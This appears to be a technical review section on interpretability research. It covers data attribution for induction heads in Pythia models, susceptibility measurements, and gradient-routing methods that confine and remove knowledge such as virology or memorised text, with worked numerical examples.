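1. *Choose a component and find when it forms.* In Pythia 14M, the researchers chose head 3 of layer 3. They tracked how strongly it attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and this score rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.
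2. *Restrict the gradients to its weights.* For an induction head, these are its query, key, value and output matrices. For a previous-token head, the query and key matrices are enough, because they determine where it attends.
3. *Replace the query loss with a measure of the component's function.* For induction heads, the measure $f$ is how much the head's own output raises the score of the token it ought to copy, in random sequences that repeat. For previous-token heads, it is the average attention to the token just before.
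4. *Score every training sequence from the period when the head forms.*

The score for a training sequence $z$ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla_C f^\top\, \hat H_C^{-1}\,\nabla_C \ell_z$$

where $C$ stands for the component's weights and $\hat H_C$ is the EK-FAC approximation of their Hessian. A positive score means that giving the sequence more weight should strengthen the function. Using random sequences in the third step prevents the head from scoring well just because it favours certain common words.

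Scoring texts while the head forms may reveal effects that are no longer visible in the finished model. But influence functions assume that training has converged, and the head is still changing fast at this stage, so the case for the method depends on results from retraining.

### Removing and repeating the high-scoring texts

For Pythia 14M, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 sequences from the chosen 1,000 steps and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In one set of runs, they blocked these sequences from changing the weights. In another, they inserted extra copies shortly before the induction score began to rise. They did the same for models with 31, 70 and 160 million weights, usually selecting about a tenth of the sequences. For comparison, they also removed or repeated random sequences.

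Removing the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. The random changes had little effect. These results held for both kinds of head, so the scores do help identify data that affects how the heads develop. But the experiments tested a large group of sequences together, so they do not show whether the score of any one sequence is accurate.

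Many of the top sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, including mathematical text in LaTeX, XML files with repeated tags, program code, database rows and apparently meaningless strings of repeated letters. Repetition could plausibly train a head to continue repetitions, so the researchers tested whether a simpler rule for choosing texts would work as well. They built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected texts, and matched it for other properties such as subject area. The texts chosen by influence still had the larger effect.

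The attribution was less specific to one head than its formula implies. In Pythia 14M, the top sequences for three induction heads overlapped heavily with each other, but much less with those for three other heads. Removing or repeating the sequences selected for one induction head also changed the scores of the others. The data therefore seems tied to the kind of function, while other factors help determine which head performs it. In Pythia 160M, the same kind of intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26, a loss of much of its induction behaviour, while other heads became stronger.

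The interventions also changed how much the models benefited from context, which Chen and colleagues measured by comparing the loss late in a passage with the average loss over its first tokens. The benefit shrank when they slowed the induction heads and grew when they strengthened them. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. An experiment that changed only the heads would give stronger evidence, because repetitive text might also teach other components to use context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors are possible.

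### Artificial texts and larger models

If repetition itself matters, artificial texts with the same structure should have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract about 900 templates from the top 2,000 sequences for Pythia 14M and to write programs that filled the templates with new content. They added between 10,000 and 100,000 of the resulting texts to training. The table gives the induction scores at the end of the period studied.

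| Model | Ordinary training | With artificial texts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.84% |
| Pythia 160M, templates from its own top texts | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.56% |

The templates from the smallest model helped every larger one. This is useful because scoring texts with a small model takes less compute, and it suggests that similar data strengthens induction heads at all four sizes. The larger benefit of the small model's templates is more surprising, and a single pair of results is not enough to explain it. The table compares the artificial texts only with ordinary training, so it cannot show whether any other repetitive text would have worked equally well.

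In Pythia 14M, artificial texts did better than real high-scoring ones when the researchers added up to 50,000, but worse when they added 100,000. The researchers suspect that the programs generating the texts produced too little variety at the larger number.

Retraining OLMo-2 1B and 7B was too expensive, so Chen and colleagues only inspected the top-ranked texts for these models. They found lists of similar phrases, tables of months and values, and fragments of code and web pages. They describe the repetition as more abstract than in the small models, though one of the top texts for the 7B model repeated "chewable tablets, magnesium" with slight changes in spelling. An induction head could plausibly learn from such texts, but a method that simply retrieves repetitive text would also find them. Without retraining, the results do not show that these texts affected how the heads formed.

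Chen and colleagues propose extending the method to sparse autoencoder features by restricting the gradients to the autoencoder's weights for the chosen feature. The top texts for a LaTeX-related feature of Pythia 70M did contain LaTeX. But researchers train the autoencoder separately, after the language model, so an example's effect on those weights is not its effect on the language model. The texts might rank highly simply because they activate the feature.

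### Half the influence, but the head still forms

Chen and colleagues found that the top 10% of sequences carried up to half of the total positive influence, which suggests that a small part of the data is responsible for the head. This seems to conflict with their finding that the induction score still rose when they blocked 95% of the sequences from changing the weights during the period they tested.

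They chose those 95% at random, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, so about 51 remained, and about one in ten of those would have been high-scoring. On average, the remaining sequences push the weights in the same direction as the full set, though with more noise. The head may therefore still need repetitive text to form. But the result shows that no particular small set of documents was essential during that period, because random blocking would have removed most of any such set.

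The runs without high-scoring sequences are a more direct test, and their heads eventually reached scores close to those in the runs with extra copies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the head develops steadily as training signal accumulates. Suppose a hypothetical head forms after accumulating 1,000 units of signal and normally receives one unit per step, half of it from the top tenth of the data. In ordinary training, it forms after 1,000 steps. Removing the top tenth delays this to 2,000 steps, while including each sequence in that tenth twice brings it forward to about 667. The head forms in every case, but someone who compared the runs at step 1,000 would think the top tenth had determined whether it formed.

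The timing of the data fits this account, since high-scoring sequences were spread evenly through the period, with no cluster just before the induction score rose. When the researchers replaced the high-scoring sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later periods, the replacements worked better than random text. The sudden rise in the score therefore did not need a sudden increase in such sequences.

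These experiments show that the selected texts control how fast the function forms, but they give much weaker evidence that the texts control whether it forms at all. Removing the top tenth still leaves at least half of the positive influence, and the changes applied only during the chosen periods. Pythia 14M, for example, had already trained on unfiltered data for 1,000 steps before the researchers blocked any. To learn whether an induction head needs repetitive text, they would have to keep nearly all such text out from the start. Chan and colleagues came closer to this in their experiments with handwritten characters, where changing the amount of repetition in the data affected whether a model could learn from context.

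### Effects that arrive through other components

Restricting the gradients to a head's own weights leaves out some of the ways in which data can help it. Let $a$ be the strength of the record that a previous-token head leaves for an induction head, $b$ the strength of the induction head's response to it, and $f=ab$ the resulting copying. If training on a text changes both, the total effect is approximately

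$$\Delta f \approx a\,\Delta b+b\,\Delta a$$

The attribution for the induction head includes only the first term. If $b$ is 0.5, a text that raises $a$ by 0.1 and leaves $b$ unchanged improves copying by 0.05, but it scores zero for the induction head. The text also has a delayed effect that neither term includes, because a stronger record makes the induction head learn faster from every later text.

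Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses these *upstream effects*. They considered adding up influence along the whole path through the network, but then a high score would not show which of the two heads had benefited. Applying the method separately to the previous-token head provides some of the missing information, but it does not show how much a change in one head later helps the other.

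The retraining tests have the opposite limitation. Blocking a sequence prevents it from changing any of the model's weights, including those of the previous-token heads, so the result combines its direct and upstream effects. The tests confirm that the selected texts help the induction head to form, but not that they do so through the head's own weights, which is the effect the formula calculates. Blocking the texts' gradients only in the head's own weights would test this.

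### Measuring a component's response to a change in the data

Mechanistic data attribution requires a measure of the component's function, so it does not work for a head whose function nobody has guessed. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses *susceptibilities*, which do not need such a guess. A susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given pattern, such as a particular token after a particular text.

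The method samples altered weights $w$ for one component, with the rest of the network fixed, much as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did for attention heads. If $L$ is the average loss and $\ell_{xy}$ the loss on token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights. The first quantity is how much a change to the component raises the average loss, and the second is the token's loss compared with the average.

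The covariance measures how the average of the first quantity responds to a change in the data. Giving a small fraction $h$ of the data's weight to this token changes the loss from $L$ to $L+h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. The sampling favours weights with low loss, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, so changing the loss also changes which weights it favours. Differentiating the average with respect to $h$ gives $n\beta\,\chi_{xy}$. One set of samples from the original distribution is therefore enough to estimate the response to thousands of such changes without retraining.

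For example, suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss on a closing bracket exceeds the average by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in those versions, the covariance is about 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on the bracket more than on other tokens, which suggests that the head helps to predict the bracket. If the differences were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.013.

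Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for about 164,000 tokens in 160 passages from each dataset they studied. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the approach to 780,000 tokens for Pythia 14M, describing each token by a list of susceptibilities. Tokens with similar lists formed recognisable clusters, such as words that start sentences, full stops in ordinary prose, and parts of mathematical notation or code. The paper reports that the model responds to hundreds of such patterns and that the structure persists in larger models.

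Susceptibilities can therefore suggest functions nobody had thought to measure, whereas mechanistic data attribution identifies training texts for a function researchers already understand. The two methods also differ mathematically. If the loss near the trained weights were exactly quadratic, the covariance between a measure of function $f$ and a text's loss would be proportional to $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, which is essentially the score that Chen and colleagues calculate. A susceptibility replaces $f$ with the average loss, whose gradient is zero at a minimum, so this term vanishes and the result depends on curvature, or how sharply the token's loss changes compared with the average when the component's weights move. The attribution score estimates whether a text strengthens or weakens a component's function, while a susceptibility is closer to a measure of how much predicting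 a token depends on the component's exact weights.

Researchers can calculate a susceptibility for text the model never trained on, so that dependence does not have to come from training on the same token. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of evidence as mainly observational, though their retraining experiments support a stronger causal claim about induction and previous-token heads. Researchers could test a susceptibility in a similar way, by training with slightly more of a pattern and measuring whether the component changes as predicted. The prediction might still fail because the other components would also adapt during training, while the sampling holds them fixed.

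## Can training be arranged so that known data shapes a known part?

Attribution works backwards from a trained network, and its results are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand which weights an example shaped. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding before training which weights each kind of data may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to do this. Confining knowledge of biology to chosen weights, for example, takes four steps.

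1. *Label the data.* Mark the texts that are about biology.
2. *Mask the gradients.* Reserve some weights for biology. When the network trains on a biology text, set the gradients for all the other weights to zero.
3. *Train* the whole network on all the data.
4. *Ablate* the reserved weights. If they alone held the knowledge of biology, the network should lose that knowledge and little else.

The masked update for weight $\theta_j$ on example $z$ is

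$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial \ell_z}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The mask affects only what the network learns from an example. All the weights still help to compute the output, and this leaves a way for data to influence weights that it cannot change directly.

Suppose a model's output is $w_1+w_2$, both weights start at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is ½. A mask restricts updates so that example A, with a target of 1, changes only $w_1$, and example B, with a target of 3, changes only $w_2$. The model trains on B first. The gradient is −3 for both weights, so $w_2$ rises to 1.5, while the mask keeps $w_1$ at 0. When the model then trains on A, its output of 1.5 is too high, so the gradient is 0.5 and $w_1$ falls to −0.25. Without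 training on B, the gradient on A would have been −1 and $w_1$ would have risen to 0.5.

B therefore changed $w_1$ even though B's gradient never reached it, because $w_1$ adjusted to $w_2$'s contribution. With $w_2$ removed, the model outputs −0.25, whereas a model that never saw B would output 0.5. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) makes the general point that withholding a dataset's gradients from some weights does not make those weights independent of the data. In this example, setting $w_2$ to zero while the model trains on A would solve the problem, because $w_1$ would then rise to 0.5, as it would without B.

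### Splitting a code in two

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Their network turned images of handwritten digits into codes of 32 numbers. They let images of digits 0 to 4 train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of digits 5 to 9 only through the other 16. They also penalised large values in the code to encourage the halves to specialise.

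As a check, a separate decoder was trained to rebuild every digit from the second half of the code alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The results hardly varied over 20 runs. This is good evidence of confinement, because withholding digits from training would not have been enough to keep information about them out of the code. An autoencoder trained on only one of the two groups of digits still produced codes from which the other group could be rebuilt accurately.

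The separation was much less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model clearly used them for general text too. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. The biology was harder to recover than general ability, but removing the neurons had not selectively removed it.

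### When other neurons depend on the reserved ones

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to confine *memorisation*, here the recall of repeated texts. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories and another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. Training on the repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons, while training on the other 20,000 could change only a second group.

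The model learned general language worse than an ordinary one, partly because the second group could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the first group made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training continued. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, the effect that pushed $w_1$ to −0.25.

With *memorisation sinks*, 70% of the MLP neurons learn from every story, and the rest form a pool of sink neurons. Each story's identification number switches on the same 30% of the pool whenever that story appears. Training on other stories keeps disturbing what the shared neurons retain of a particular story, but it disturbs that story's sink neurons less often, so the memorised details build up there. The shared neurons also cannot rely heavily on any one story's sink neurons, since those are usually switched off.

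The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model after the whole pool was removed. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text. The method also depends on recognising repeats. It still worked when up to 10% of them had wrong identification numbers, but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%.

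### Unlabelled data and leakage

Real labels are incomplete. If developers filter biology out of the training data but miss some texts, the model learns from those. Gradient routing may be less affected because of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Training on labelled texts builds useful features in the reserved weights, and those features also help predict unlabelled texts on the same subject. The errors on those texts are therefore smaller, so the other weights learn less from them.

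In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed stories about forests and trees more effectively than filtering did when some of those stories had no label. But performance on the other stories got worse in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe their method, *selective gradient masking*, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in every layer, and treats three kinds of data differently. They measured how much the rest of the network learns from unlabelled data.

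| Data | Reserved weights during the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The second row shows the remedy from the two-weight example, but the researchers applied it to only 10% or 25% of the data on other subjects and treated the rest as unlabelled.

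They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To calculate *leakage*, they removed the reserved weights, measured the loss on Spanish, and found how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They divided this by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. With 144 million unlabelled tokens, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. In this model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

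These figures may be too low. Removing weights can make a model give Spanish tokens extremely low probabilities even if the remaining weights still encode some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results on Spanish but not in the leakage figures. The trend with size is also hard to interpret, because the larger models were trained on more data and had a smaller share of their weights reserved.

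The gradients partly support absorption. With the masks off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the reserved weights, but the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the other weights. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size.

### Related subjects, and relearning what was removed

A network can also learn biology from articles on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared selective masking with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given loss on general knowledge, masking gave a higher loss on biology than either filter. It also preserved some knowledge of the related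 subjects that the strict filter lost. Masking needed about 5 or 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

If the knowledge had only been suppressed, a little more training should restore it. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. The masked and strictly filtered models took 350 steps and the weakly filtered one took 325. A model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, took only 50. The 350 steps included about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds as much as in the original training data, so the masked model seems to have relearned much of the subject from scratch. Its slightly worse general performance may explain part of its slow relearning, since it later recovered at the same rate as a weakly filtered model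 with an equal general loss.

### Several removable parts in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP. The virology module learns from every virology batch, but in the main experiment the rest of the model also learned from half of those batches, so the design does not completely confine virology data to its module.

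The measure of performance was the *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a model with 800 million weights and only half of the data labelled, GRAM's average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Learning general language also lowers the loss on virology, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the specialist knowledge remained. With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as filtering, but so did a simpler method that trained a general model first and then added a separate LoRA module for each subject.

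GRAM performed much like filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, which the researchers trained only once, and the relearning test used only about half a million tokens. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and says it has not applied GRAM to any production model.

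*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that such methods require training from scratch, because a finished model's knowledge is already spread across its weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead freezes pretrained models with up to 32 billion weights and routes new learning into added modules. This can confine what a model learns from then on, but not what it learned in pretraining.

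### Experts trained separately

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, kept the datasets apart throughout training. They began with a public model of seven billion weights. For each of seven other datasets, including news, mathematics and code, they copied the model's MLPs and trained the copy on that dataset alongside the frozen original. They then combined the copies as experts in a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion weights. The frozen original weights could not adapt to an expert, and the experts never trained together. Removing the news expert worsened the model's news writing but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

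An optional final step weakens this separation. A classifier trained on each private dataset picks similar public texts, and training on these texts adjusts the router for all the experts. So the news data can influence weights that remain after the news expert is removed, even though those weights were never trained on it directly. The effect is probably small, and the model works without this step.

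Removing a dataset's influence also does not remove the ability that the dataset supports. The researchers used a classifier to exclude news from the public model's training data, but that model still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

Keeping the data apart lowered scores moderately. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 but used twice as much compute. A model trained jointly on half the data, with the same compute as the four-expert version, averaged 46.3.

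### A partly known answer for attribution

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that it is circular to judge one method for locating knowledge by the weights that another picks out. They therefore trained models with one and seven billion weights on invented people's details, such as phone numbers, and controlled which weights learned them. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

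Researchers used the models to test methods for removing knowledge. Existing methods mostly changed the wrong weights, even when the models' answers suggested that the removal had worked. When they restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it removed the knowledge well and made it hard to recover.

Researchers could also use networks like these to test methods that attribute influence to individual components. Suppose a biology text could change only the reserved weights. A method that simply compares gradients may still attribute some of the text's influence to the other weights, because the text's gradient for those weights is not zero, even though the mask stopped the text from changing them. Researchers would know that this attribution was wrong as an account of which weights the text changed directly.

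However, the mask does not show the text's total effect. In the two-weight example, removing B changes $w_1$ by 0.75 even though B could not change it directly. A fair test would have to retrain without B or trace B's effects through training with the masks included. The mask also does not identify every weight needed to recall a fact. A phone number stored in the assigned 5% is useful only if the other weights can process the question.

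### Why enforced separation says little about ordinary training

Boglioni and colleagues chose their weights at random, yet the models still learned many of the details. A network can evidently store information in an arbitrary set of weights if training prevents it from using any others. Similarly, Wang and Veitch's trained edits could work in randomly chosen attention heads. Success with a mask therefore shows that a part of a network can hold some knowledge, but ordinary training might not put it there.

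Some direct evidence indicates that ordinary training mixes functions more. Ghosal and colleagues trained models without masks and then tried to remove the neurons responsible for memorised text. Removing memorised stories damaged general ability more than removing random strings of tokens. They also proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that separates memorisation from general features.

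Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six versions of the 254-million-weight Wikipedia model on the same data, varying the share of training steps that used selective masking from 0 to 100%. With more masking, the final-layer vectors for biology articles became more distinct from those for other articles. They then applied three methods for removing biology knowledge, none of which used information about the reserved weights.

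For the same increase in the loss on biology, general performance fell about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models under two of the removal methods. Under the third, it fell only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models, and their measure of separation covers only the last layer. But all six models had the same data and removal methods, so the differences must come from how the researchers trained them. Ordinary training on the same articles left biology harder to separate from everything else.
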